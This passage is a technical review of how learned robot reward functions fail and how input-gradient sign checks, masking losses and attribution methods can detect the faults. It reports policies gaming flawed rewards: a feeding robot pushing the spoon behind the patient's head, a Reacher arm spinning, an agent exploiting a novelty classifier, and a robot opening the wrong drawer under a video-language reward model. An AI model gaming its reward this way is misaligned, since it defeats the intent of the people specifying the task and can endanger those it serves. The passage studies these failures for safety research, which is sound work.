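They also tried hiding relevant inputs. When the learned Feeding reward had no information about the food, the policy trained on it brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded in only 4.0% of trials. A policy with the same inputs but trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0%. The policy therefore didn't need information about the food to do the task, but the reward needed it to penalise spilling. The map of the learned reward showed too much weight on one joint angle, two parts of the action and `diff_y`.

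The reward with access to all inputs reached a 97.3% success rate in this experiment, compared with 60.3% in the main results. The probable reason is a larger network, since Feeding with the largest dataset was the only setting that improved steadily as the network grew. The same network may also have been used for the distractor result, because this reward and the Feeding reward with distractors have identical estimates (4.732) of how far the policy had moved from the training data. The researchers made these estimates by training a classifier to distinguish each policy's states and actions from those in the training data. If the two rewards are the same network, the policy was already succeeding nearly every time with distractors present, and removing them could hardly have improved it.

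Itch Scratching remained unsolved after the researchers added data, enlarged the network and removed the distractors. Performance improved sharply only when they gave the network an extra input indicating whether a scratch had just happened. They suspect that using a few features that correlate with reward throughout a trajectory is easier for the network than learning a rule in which many features matter only in certain situations.

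### Distances that reverse outside the training data

Tien and colleagues also measured how far the learned rewards were from the true ones with EPIC, the distance that ignores scale and potential shaping. They computed it on the states from reward training and again on states the agent visited during reinforcement learning:

| Learned reward | Distance on reward-training states | Distance on the agent's states |
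|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers of 256 units | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Hidden layers of 128 and 64 units | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Feeding, labels with simulated human errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Feeding, error-free labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| Feeding, all features visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |

In the first two pairs of rows, the larger network is closer to the true reward than the smaller one on the training states, and the reward trained on imperfect labels is closer than the one trained on perfect labels. Both orders reverse on the states that the agent reaches, so someone who chose between these rewards using training states would choose the wrong one both times. When the food was hidden, the order was correct on both sets of states, probably because the missing information also affected the training data.

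Fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong in the simulations of an error-prone person. Adding comparisons in these simulations made the policies worse, even though the share of wrong labels stayed about the same. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than rewards with 98.5%.

A gradient map of the successful training trajectories could have been similarly misleading, because the sign on `diff_y` was correct in front of the patient's face.

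### How much the maps prove

The Feeding map is the most convincing of the three. The gradient's sign should reverse at a known point, but it stayed positive after the robot passed that point. The gap in the training data could explain this error, and the robot moved as it would under a reward with the wrong sign there.

The signs in the Reacher map are harder to judge. Tien and colleagues treat the positive slope on `diff_y` as an error because the reward should fall as the difference grows, but this holds only when `diff_y` is positive. When it is negative, raising it brings the fingertip closer to the target, so a positive slope is correct. The range plot can't show which case applies, because it shows how much a feature varied and not whether it was above or below zero. A proper sign check requires the value of `diff_y` at each time step alongside its gradient.

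The torques have the same problem. The true reward subtracts the squared size of the action, so its derivative with respect to each torque is minus twice that torque, which is positive whenever the torque is negative. Tien and colleagues supported their interpretation with the map of a reward trained without distractors, where the gradient was mostly negative. The comparison with a better reward is useful, but the two policies may have applied torque in different directions. Joint speed is a clearer case because its correct derivative is zero everywhere.

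Even a definite disagreement in sign could be harmless, because a reward that takes the state and action can contain potential-based shaping. The comparison of policies rules out shaping as the full explanation, since shaping alone would not have made spinning better than reaching the target. But shaping could still explain the disagreement for any particular input.

There is also evidence that the maps can highlight the wrong cause. Tien and colleagues mention that the reward with full information about the food had a similarly large weight on `diff_y`. The policy trained on that reward succeeded 97.3% of the time, so a large weight on this feature doesn't reliably indicate failure.

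The researchers interpreted all the maps by eye, made each one from a single trajectory, and already knew how the policies had failed. They also had to finish training a policy before they could make its map, and by then a video would have revealed the spinning arm just as well. The maps added a plausible explanation of why the arm was spinning. Nobody tested whether a person who saw only the maps could have predicted the failures or told the bad rewards from good ones.

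### Collecting better comparisons

Because the policies failed by leaving the training data, Tien and colleagues subtracted a penalty based on their classifier's estimate of how unusual each state and action was. They tried four penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 10, and the policies got worse. The agent apparently found ways to exploit the classifier as well as the reward.

They also added comparisons from states the agent was reaching. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original data, and continued training the reward and the policy. This should have exposed a mistake such as the one behind the patient's head. Test error stayed very low, but the policies performed poorly.

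Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, had more success by choosing among existing trajectories. They built six small gridworld tasks with deliberately included spurious features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves. In the training data the agent usually stops only at the goal, so still water predicts success, and a network may learn to reward standing still anywhere.

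Chen and colleagues' method keeps a list of trajectories ranked from best to worst. It estimates which unranked trajectory would be most informative about the reward, collects enough comparisons to place that trajectory in the list, and then infers how it compares with all the others. With five runs per task, the average return rose from 8.70 to 17.65 in a task with lava and from 12.90 to 18.13 in an empty room. Most of the gain came because the reward settled on the spurious goal in fewer runs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical evidence is weak, and every method did badly on a task where the agent had to find the right door.

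In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for gaps in demonstrations instead. If people consistently keep a cup upright, its angle will vary little between demonstrations. If its distance from a laptop varies a lot, either they don't care about the laptop or they weren't paying attention to it. The robot identifies such features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

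In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot named the neglected feature in its request for demonstrations. Demonstrations given without this explanation made the reward worse by 0.018, and watching the robot's current behaviour first didn't help. The improvement is small, and the researchers made sure that the robot always named the correct feature.

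### Training rewards to ignore irrelevant inputs

Another approach is to tell the network which inputs should matter. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) asks people which features affected their choice, then creates extra training examples by swapping the features that didn't. For instance, if a person cares about the size of a box but not its colour, the colour can change and the label stays the same. The method needs inputs that are easy to swap, and swapping is harder with text.

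Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, put a similar requirement into the training loss. Their reward takes an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", and a language model lists which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant to it. During training, they add random noise to each irrelevant number separately and penalise any change in the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j}\,(1-m_j)\,\bigl|r(s^{(j)})-r(s)\bigr|.$$

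Here $m_j$ is 1 if input $j$ is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state with noise added to input $j$. For small noise, the change in reward is approximately the noise times the partial derivative, so the loss pushes the gradient on irrelevant inputs towards zero. This in effect trains the network to pass one part of a gradient check. With larger noise, the loss also covers some distance around each state.

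In simulation, an earlier method that used the instruction only as an extra input needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well. On a real robot, the new rewards changed less when noise was added to irrelevant inputs. The gap between the trajectories chosen using these rewards and the best available was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier method, or 59.4% smaller when the list of relevant inputs was perfect.

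With clear instructions, the language model's lists included every relevant input, but about a fifth of the inputs they listed were irrelevant. With ambiguous instructions such as "Stay away", nearly half of the listed inputs were irrelevant, and the lists missed 9% of the relevant ones. Penalising sensitivity was more robust to these errors than setting the supposedly irrelevant inputs to zero, which discards their information completely.

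Hwang and colleagues, a separate group, used the reasons people gave for a preference to solve their problem of the large red box and the small blue one. Their network represents each trajectory as a vector, and a language model represents the stated reason, such as "the cube is larger", as another vector. Training splits the trajectory's vector into a part in the direction of the reason's vector and a remainder. It makes the first part explain the preference and discourages the remainder from contributing.

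They tested the rewards by swapping the colours of the cubes. On the task of picking up the larger cube, a standard reward trained on images of this task and one other ranked 87.0% of pairs correctly with the original colours but only 16.7% after the swap. It had mostly learned to favour the familiar colour. A reward also trained with reasons ranked 70.7% correctly after the swap. When the inputs were numbers instead of images, reasons raised accuracy from 60.0% to 82.0%, and supplying them for only a quarter of the comparisons gave 78.3%. These experiments were all in simulation with automatically generated reasons, and real explanations would be less consistent.

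During training, *Tell me why* (2024) computes SmoothGrad maps of the reward with respect to the state and action and compares them with people's annotations of which time steps were important. The annotations cover whole time steps, so people can mark the moment when the spoon passes the head as important, but they can't specify that the slope on `diff_y` should be negative there. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects reasons as labels and trains the reward network to predict them along with the reward.

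When no one can say which inputs matter, differences between demonstrators may help identify them. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) adds a penalty that favours features whose relation to behaviour stays the same across groups of demonstrations. Policies trained on the resulting rewards performed better when the environment changed. The penalty's strength needs tuning for each dataset, and the method can keep too few features.

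Most of these methods would help with the irrelevant joint speeds in Reacher but much less with the Feeding error. A person would correctly say that the spoon's position relative to the mouth matters, so the masking loss would not apply to `diff_y`, and the network could still learn the wrong slope for positions behind the head.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Recent robot rewards often come from large models that score video against a written instruction. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found that such a reward can cause a failure that neither test accuracy nor the policy's success rate reveals. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from a reward model called Robometer. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of trials in which it failed by opening a different drawer rose by 10.9 points.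 Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points.

When Luo and colleagues compared random pairs of successful and failed trials, Robometer scored the success higher 85.0% of the time. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, the figure was only 53.9%, little better than chance. In most failed trials in the test data, the robot accomplished almost nothing, and these easy cases made the reward model look accurate. When the instruction was changed to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to trials that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

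The researchers derived a rule for when such failures will increase. Suppose training maximises reward with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the initial policy. The best policy then multiplies the probability of each trajectory by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. When the penalty is strong, the new probability of an outcome $c$ is approximately

$$p(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right],$$

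where $p_0(c)$ is its initial probability, $\bar r_c$ its average reward and $\bar r$ the average over all trials. Wrong-drawer failures had an average reward of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 overall. Since 0.61 is well above 0.32, the rule predicts that training will make them more common, even though successes score slightly higher.

The check involves running the initial policy a few hundred times and labeling the outcomes, and it requires no training. Its predictions were correct in all nine cases where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In a task where the robot had to stack a red cube, they compared wrong-cube stacks with correct ones because the initial policy chose between the two cubes by position. The check identified one of three arrangements as risky. Training then raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%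 in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

Their repair prevents the reward from responding to objects that the instruction doesn't mention. After each trial, they put those objects back in their original positions in the simulator, render the images again and score the new images. Wrong-drawer failures then scored 0.19 on average, below the overall mean of 0.27, and training no longer made them noticeably more common. In 120 real-robot trials per condition, policies trained on the original Robometer scores opened the wrong drawer and failed 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.8% with the repaired scores and 8.3% before any training.

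This repair leaves the reward network unchanged, unlike the masking loss. It needs a simulator in which the objects can be moved, and Luo and colleagues tested it on only two tasks. They also tried a simpler rule, giving zero reward whenever another object moved, but this failed in the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the neighbouring drawers.

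## The feeding error worked through with numbers

We can use a simplified version of the feeding task, with made-up numbers, to calculate what the learned reward's gradient should have been behind the patient's head and to see why the comparisons didn't expose the wrong sign. The true reward in this version is minus the distance between the spoon and the mouth, without the real task's other terms.

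### Where the sign reverses

Write $d = (d_x, d_y, d_z)$ for the spoon's position minus the mouth's position, in metres. In front of the face $d_y$ is negative, behind the mouth it is positive, and $d_z$ is the height above the mouth. The true reward is

$$R(d) = -\lVert d\rVert = -\sqrt{d_x^2+d_y^2+d_z^2}.$$

By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial d_y} = -\frac{2d_y}{2\sqrt{d_x^2+d_y^2+d_z^2}} = -\frac{d_y}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

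The other two components work the same way, so $\nabla R = -d/\lVert d\rVert$. This vector has length 1 and points from the spoon to the mouth. Its $y$ component has the opposite sign to $d_y$, so it reverses when the spoon passes the mouth.

Suppose the learned reward is $\hat R = w\,d_y$ with $w > 0$. It uses the signed difference where it should use the distance, and its gradient is the same everywhere. The two rewards compare as follows when the spoon is 10 cm too high and 30 cm in front of the mouth or behind it:

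| Spoon position $d$ | True reward | True gradient | Learned reward | Learned gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.3, 0.1), in front | −0.316 | (0, +0.95, −0.32) | $-0.3w$ | (0, $+w$, 0) |
| (0, 0.3, 0.1), behind | −0.316 | (0, −0.95, −0.32) | $+0.3w$ | (0, $+w$, 0) |

Both rewards rise with $d_y$ while the spoon is in front of the face. Once the spoon is behind the face, the true reward falls but the learned one keeps rising, so a robot trained on the learned reward will push the spoon as far back as its arm can reach.

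### Why the comparisons miss it

This example uses 20 spoon positions, all 10 cm above the mouth. Nineteen are in front of it, at 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 38 cm, and one is 11 cm behind it. These make 190 pairs. In the 171 pairs where both positions are in front, both rewards are higher for the closer one. In the other 19 pairs, the learned reward is always higher for the position behind the mouth. That happens to be right in 14 of them, because the other position is more than 11 cm in front of the mouth, and wrong in five. The learned reward therefore ranks 185 of the 190 pairs correctly, or 97.4%.

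More generally, suppose a share $q$ of the positions are behind the head and the distances are spread in the same way on both sides. The learned reward is right about every pair in front, wrong about every pair behind, and right about half of the mixed pairs. Its accuracy is

$$(1-q)^2 + \tfrac12\cdot 2q(1-q) = 1-q.$$

If 3% of the data lie behind the head, a reward that is completely wrong there still scores 97%. The real data were similarly lopsided. Tien and colleagues found far more low-reward states at negative values of `diff_y` than at positive ones, so a higher `diff_y` usually meant a higher reward.

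### The check, step by step

1. Divide the states into regions and write down the expected sign of each derivative in each region, before looking at the network. For $d_y$ this is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it.
2. Sample states from every region, including regions that the training data barely cover.
3. Compute the learned reward's gradient at each sampled state.
4. Report the share of states where the sign agrees, separately for each region.
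5. Compare sizes, both as ratios between derivatives and after multiplying each derivative by the range of its input.
6. Confirm anything surprising by changing the input by a realistic amount and recomputing the reward.

For $w\,d_y$, the sign of the $d_y$ derivative agrees at 100% of the states in front and 0% of those behind. Pooling states sampled in the same proportions as the 20 positions above would give 95% agreement, which is no more useful than the accuracy was.

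Sampling every region also helps avoid misinterpreting a zero gradient. *Null importance* (2026) points out that an input can have zero gradient at one observation even though the function depends on it elsewhere. The input doesn't matter in a region only if its gradient is zero throughout that region.

### The same check on models of travel choices

Transport researchers have measured this kind of agreement on networks that learn from human choices to predict whether somebody will drive, walk or take the train. The networks compute a utility for each option and turn the utilities into probabilities with a softmax, so utility plays the same role as reward in the Bradley–Terry model. The expected sign comes from economics, since raising the cost of an option should make people less likely to choose it.

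Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, reported the share of travellers for whom the derivative had the expected sign. In their hardest test, they sorted 10,000 London trips by cost, trained on the cheaper 80% and tested on the rest:

| Model | Test accuracy | Share with the expected sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 77.7% | 18.5% |
| Linear utility model | 78.0% | 98.0% |
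| Network with a penalty on wrong signs | 79.4% | 97.9% |

The ordinary network was about as accurate as the linear model, but for more than four in five travellers it lacked the expected response to a higher fare. As in the feeding task, these failures were mostly outside the training range. On Chicago trips, ordinary networks had the expected sign for 88.8% of travellers when tested on a random sample of trips and for 31.7% when tested on the most expensive trips.

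A check also needs a rule for derivatives close to zero. Feng and colleagues used a strict version, which requires the derivative to be clearly negative, and a lenient one, which also accepts values around zero and so would pass a reward that doesn't depend on the input. When they heavily penalised the size of all the gradients, the lenient score approached 100% and the strict score approached 0%, because the networks had almost stopped responding to cost.

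An earlier paper with the same main title, *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis* (2018), found that networks trained on the same data with the same settings can have different gradients. Feng and colleagues therefore averaged their results over ten trained networks. A sign check meant to judge a reward's training method should also cover several training runs, while a check meant to approve one particular reward network should be run on that network.

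The sign may also be wrong in only part of an input's range. *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Discrete Choice Models* (2023) shows a network that predicts *more* car travel when train fares fall by up to 30%. A check at a single train fare could easily miss such an error.

### Comparing sizes

The ratio between two derivatives of the same reward doesn't depend on the reward's scale, although the size of each derivative does. For the true feeding reward, the $y$ derivative divided by the $z$ derivative is $d_y/d_z$. With the spoon 10 cm above the mouth, this ratio is −3 when the spoon is 30 cm in front of the mouth and −0.5 when it is 5 cm in front. The ratio changes because height matters more as the spoon gets closer.

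The $z$ derivative of the learned reward $w\,d_y$ is zero at every distance. Someone could tell from this that the reward isn't measuring a distance, even if they checked only states in front of the face, where the sign of the $d_y$ derivative is correct. In a trained network the $z$ derivative would probably be small rather than exactly zero, but the ratio should still change as the spoon approaches.

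Ratios compare equal steps in each input, but real inputs vary by different amounts. Suppose another reward loses 1 for each metre of distance and gains 0.02 for each radian per second of joint speed. If distance varies by 0.3 m, it can change the reward by 0.3. If joint speed varies by 5 radians per second in the training data, it can change the reward by only 0.1 and looks unimportant. But if the trained robot spins its arm and the range grows to 50 radians per second, speed can change the reward by 1.0, more than three times as much as distance. The Reacher reward failed in this way. Multiplying the derivative by the input's range is exact only where the derivative is constant, but it is a quick way to decide which inputs to test properly.

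Testing an input properly means changing it by a realistic amount. Moving the spoon 5 cm further back from $(0, 0.3, 0.1)$ changes the true reward by −0.048, close to the −0.047 that the gradient predicts, while the learned reward rises by $0.05w$. A larger change is more informative. Moving the spoon from 30 cm in front of the mouth to 30 cm behind it doesn't change its distance to the mouth, so the true reward should stay the same, but the learned reward rises by $0.6w$. Potential shaping could also cause a difference like this without changing the best behaviour, so the test shows that the two rewards differ but doesn't prove that the robot will fail.

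### Close to the reversal

The true derivative usually changes smoothly as the spoon passes the mouth. If the spoon is 10 cm too high, the derivative in $d_y$ is +0.20 when the spoon is 2 cm in front of the mouth, 0 when it is directly above it, and −0.20 when it is 2 cm behind. The derivative jumps from +1 to −1 only when the spoon is exactly in line with the mouth.

In many reward networks, the input gradient can change only in jumps. Tien and colleagues used leaky ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged and multiply negative ones by a small constant. A network of these units is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and changes abruptly at the boundaries. The gradient's sign may therefore switch a little early or late.

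For example, take a spoon that moves along the line through the mouth, and a learned reward whose boundary is 4 cm too far back:

$$\hat R = \begin{cases} d_y & \text{if } d_y \le 0.04,\\ 0.08 - d_y & \text{if } d_y > 0.04.\end{cases}$$

The sign is wrong only in the first 4 cm behind the mouth. If the sampled states are evenly spread from 40 cm in front of the mouth to 40 cm behind it, 95% of the signs agree. If all the states sampled behind the mouth are within 4 cm of it, none of the signs for those states agree. Neither percentage is a good measure of the fault. The reward is highest when the spoon is 4 cm past the mouth, and a 4 cm error would be dangerous when feeding a person but might not matter when dropping a parcel into a bin.

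It is more useful to move the spoon along a line and report where the derivative changes sign. Someone who also wants an agreement score can leave out a narrow band around the mouth, its width based on how much error the task allows.

If the data contain no examples behind the head, the training loss doesn't require a boundary near the mouth. The linear piece that fits the last few centimetres in front may continue behind the head with the same slope, which would produce the nearly constant gradient that Tien and colleagues found.

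### Inputs that cannot change separately

So far $d$ has been the only input, but robot reward functions often receive the same information more than once. In Itch Scratching, Tien and colleagues' network received the tool's position $p$, the target's position $t$ and the difference $d = p - t$. In Feeding, it received the spoon's position, the head's position and orientation, and the difference between the spoon and the mouth.

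The partial derivative in $d_y$ then describes an impossible change, in which the difference changes while both positions stay the same. When the spoon really moves, $p_y$ and $d_y$ change by the same amount. For a learned reward $F(p,t,d)$, the effect of moving the spoon is therefore

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_y} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial d_y}.$$

Consider the reward

$$F = -\lVert d\rVert - 2\,(p_y - t_y - d_y).$$

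The bracket is zero for every real input, so this reward always equals the true one. Its derivatives at the two positions from before are:

| Derivative | 30 cm in front | 30 cm behind |
|---|---|---|
| In $d_y$ | +2.95 | +1.05 |
| In $p_y$ | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Sum, the effect of moving the spoon | +0.95 | −0.95 |

This reward is correct, but a map of $d_y$ alone would be positive on both sides of the mouth, just like the map of the faulty reward.

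The opposite mistake is possible too. The reward

$$F = w(p_y - t_y) + \lVert p-t\rVert - \lVert d\rVert$$

equals $w\,d_y$ on every real input, so it is exactly as faulty as before. Yet its derivative in $d_y$ is $-d_y/\lVert d\rVert$, which reverses perfectly at the mouth. The error only appears when we add the derivative in $p_y$, which brings the sum to $w$ on both sides.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, used the same algebra to show how a bank could disguise a sexist loan model. The model puts a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score. Every decision stays the same, but the weights are now 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on tax, so gender looks irrelevant. They also proved a general version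 for curved data and neural networks, in which the gradient can take almost any value in directions where the data never vary.

This can affect a reward network even if nobody is cheating. Training doesn't determine how the reward responds to impossible combinations of $p$, $t$ and $d$, so the split between the derivatives may depend on the network's random starting weights.

Anders and colleagues recommend projecting the gradient onto the directions in which the data can move. For the correct reward above, this removes the effect of the extra term. In front of the mouth, the projected gradient has components of +0.32 on $p_y$ and +0.63 on $d_y$, which add up to +0.95 as they should. Both signs reverse behind the mouth.

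The projection is easy here because we know the relation $d = p - t$. For images, researchers have to estimate the possible directions. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, estimated them using a network that generates digits from ten numbers, so each 1,024-pixel image could vary in only ten directions. The part of a classifier's gradient along those directions had a recognisable structure, and the rest was scattered spots. The classifier was over 99% accurate, but the researchers found that good accuracy on new images doesn't by itself align the gradient with the possible directions.

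This makes the maps of the real robot rewards harder to interpret. The positive slopes on two components of the distance to the itch are partial derivatives with $p$ and $t$ held fixed, so they must be added to the slopes on the tool's position to find which movement the reward favours. The same applies to `diff_y` in Feeding, although the robot's behaviour there supports the original interpretation. Tien and colleagues also list the spoon's position as a distractor, which is reasonable only because the difference is a separate input. A network that computed $-\lVert p-t\rVert$ would be correct but have zero gradient on $d$ and a large gradient on the supposed distractor.

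### Which derivatives to add together

It might seem safest to add the effects of all the inputs that tend to change together. *Model Interpretation* (2018) gives a formula for this. If input $x_k$ follows $x_j$ on average according to a function $m_k(x_j)$, the total effect of $x_j$ is

$$\frac{df}{dx_j} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} + \sum_{k\ne j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\,\frac{dm_k}{dx_j}.$$

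In a sign check, adding the effects of inputs that are only correlated in the training data would be a mistake. In the earlier gripper example, a lamp brightens as the gripper gets closer, and the faulty reward is $d + 3\ell - 3$. The lamp's brightness $\ell$ was $1-d$ throughout the data, so the total derivative in distance is $1 + 3\times(-1) = -2$, which is the correct value. Adding the effects therefore hides the spurious feature that the check was meant to find. The sum should include only inputs that *must* change together, such as a position and a difference computed from it.

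Some cases fall in between. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (Yun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model of travel choices that uses both income and car ownership. Raising income while holding car ownership fixed leaves out the effect of people buying cars because their income rose. Whether to include that effect depends on the question.

A robot's joints raise a similar difficulty. The spoon can't move unless some of the seven joint angles change, and different combinations of changes may produce the same movement, so there is no single correct sum. It's better to choose a movement the robot could make, recompute all the inputs in the simulator and compare the rewards.

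### Asking people for the expected signs

Even if the true reward is unknown, a carer could say that the spoon should get closer to the mouth from either side, and that it shouldn't matter where in the room the patient sits. The second expectation can be tested precisely. Moving the spoon and the patient together changes $p$ and $t$ equally and leaves $d$ unchanged, so the derivatives with respect to $p_y$ and $t_y$ should sum to zero.

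People will find it much harder to say how many centimetres of distance are worth one newton of pressure, so the expected sizes will usually be missing. They may not expect a particular sign for every derivative either. Feng and colleagues let the modeller expect a positive derivative, a negative one or any value. In their experiments, they imposed a sign only on the effect of an option's own cost or travel time, which they considered the least controversial choice. They also allow that some travellers may really respond unusually to prices, so a disagreement could mean that the expectation was wrong.

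Their penalty on wrong signs could in principle correct the feeding error, whereas a penalty on sensitivity to irrelevant inputs could not. Higher cost should make a trip less attractive at every price, so enforcing the sign on cheap trips could also help with expensive ones. In Feeding, however, the correct sign changes at the mouth, so enforcing a positive slope in front of the face would not correct the slope behind it. The penalty would need constructed states behind the face.

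*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes REVEALE, a method in which a human tester checks a learned reward through its attributions. REVEALE learns a probability distribution over reward functions from ranked trajectories and takes the most likely one. At each of a set of test states, it shows the tester the reward and each feature's share of it. The tester approves or rejects this explanation. After a rejection, the tester either supplies the correct attribution or chooses between the rejected explanation and one from another plausible reward function. REVEALE then updates the distribution and repeats the tests until the reward passes them all.

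In their example, a self-driving car has learned from trips on which dogs always crossed the road with their owners. It might have learned to stop for a pedestrian with dogs but not for a dog alone. A follow-up paper, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, gives a possible explanation for a scene with a pedestrian and dogs: 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the combination and 0.1 for other objects. The tester can see from the low number for dogs that the car may not stop for a dog alone, a situation that never occurred in the data.

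The method can use signed gradients or absolute ones, and the difference matters a lot. If the reward is linear, a single correct signed gradient gives all the weights. A correct absolute gradient gives only their sizes, which leaves up to $2^n$ combinations of signs for $n$ features. Mahmud and colleagues measured the average true reward of the resulting policies in five small tasks. The middle two columns show the results when the tester ranked pairs of explanations:

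| Task | Trajectories only | With signed gradients | With absolute gradients | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

In DogWalk, feedback on absolute gradients was worse than no feedback, because it showed that dogs matter but not whether meeting one is good or bad. In WaterWorld, the uncertainty was whether the penalty came from the water itself or from its location on the grid, so absolute gradients were enough. Collecting more trajectories could not replace the explanations, because accuracy on new situations stopped improving after 128 trajectories for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks.

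These results come from 60 random seeds per experiment, and Mahmud and colleagues describe no study with human testers. Their analysis also assumes that all feedback is correct. The experiments therefore show how much accurate judgements of attributions would help, but not whether people can make them. Their tasks had a handful of named features, whereas the Feeding reward had 40 inputs, some of which can't change separately.

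The choice of test states is also a problem for a reward like the one in Feeding. Mahmud and colleagues took theirs from the training trajectories. That works for a linear reward because its gradient is the same everywhere. In LavaLand, for example, lava never appeared in training, but the gradient at any ordinary state still includes the weight on lava. In Feeding, a tester who saw $w\,d_y$ only at states in front of the face would always see the correct sign on $d_y$. They might notice that height had no effect, but to see the wrong sign they would need to test a state with the spoon behind the head. The follow-up paper lists finding more informative test examples as future work, along with guarantees that allow for a tester who makes mistakes.

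## Tests and proofs of what input gradients can show

Even at well-chosen test states, an input that matters can have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the function has *saturated*, so its derivative is 0, even though lowering $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

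Rewards can saturate too. A reward for holding a cup might rise with grip force up to 5 newtons and then level off. If the trained robot always grips with 8 newtons, a saliency map of its trajectory shows zero for grip force at every step. This is correct, and the true reward's gradient is also zero there, so the learned reward passes a sign check. But it would be wrong to conclude that the reward does not depend on grip force, because it would fall if the grip dropped below 5 newtons.

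### Integrated gradients and baselines

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is integrated gradients, which adds up the derivatives along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. In general, the attributions of all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

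The attribution depends on the baseline. In the example, it is 0 with a baseline of 1 instead of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, such as a black image for a classifier. That advice doesn't help with a reward learned from preferences, because the reward's zero point is arbitrary.

An all-zero input can mean different things depending on how the inputs are encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give the same outputs for handwritten digits, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients are identical. Their integrated gradients differ if the baseline is zero, which is black for the first network and white for the second, but agree if the baseline is a black image for both. A robot's coordinates have the same problem because the zero point might be the robot's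 base in one program and the corner of the table in another.

Integrated gradients also can't replace the derivative in a sign check. Take the feeding example on the line through the mouth, where the true reward is $-|d_y|$ and the faulty one is $d_y$, and use the mouth as the baseline:

| Spoon position | Derivative of true reward | Integrated gradient of true reward | Integrated gradient of faulty reward |
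|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | +1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 30 cm behind | −1 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The true reward's attribution is negative on both sides of the mouth because either position is 0.3 worse than the mouth. Someone who expected the sign to reverse there would wrongly reject the true reward. The method exposes the faulty reward behind the mouth only if one compares its integrated gradient with the true reward's.

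Saturation can also cause problems along the path, so *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) proposes computing attributions where the model makes its decision.

### Steps and smoothing

Some reward functions have a zero gradient almost everywhere. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 when its fingertip is within 5 cm of a target and 0 otherwise. The reward depends only on distance, but its derivative with respect to distance is zero everywhere except at 5 cm, where it doesn't exist.

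A neural network fitted to this reward will usually replace the step with a steep slope. If it computes $1/(1+e^{200(d-0.05)})$, with $d$ in metres, the derivative is −50 at 5 cm, −0.009 at 10 cm and about $-2\times10^{-11}$ at 20 cm. The derivative has the right sign at every distance, but at 20 cm even a tiny fitting error would swamp it.

One might hope that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, would help:

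$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla R(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

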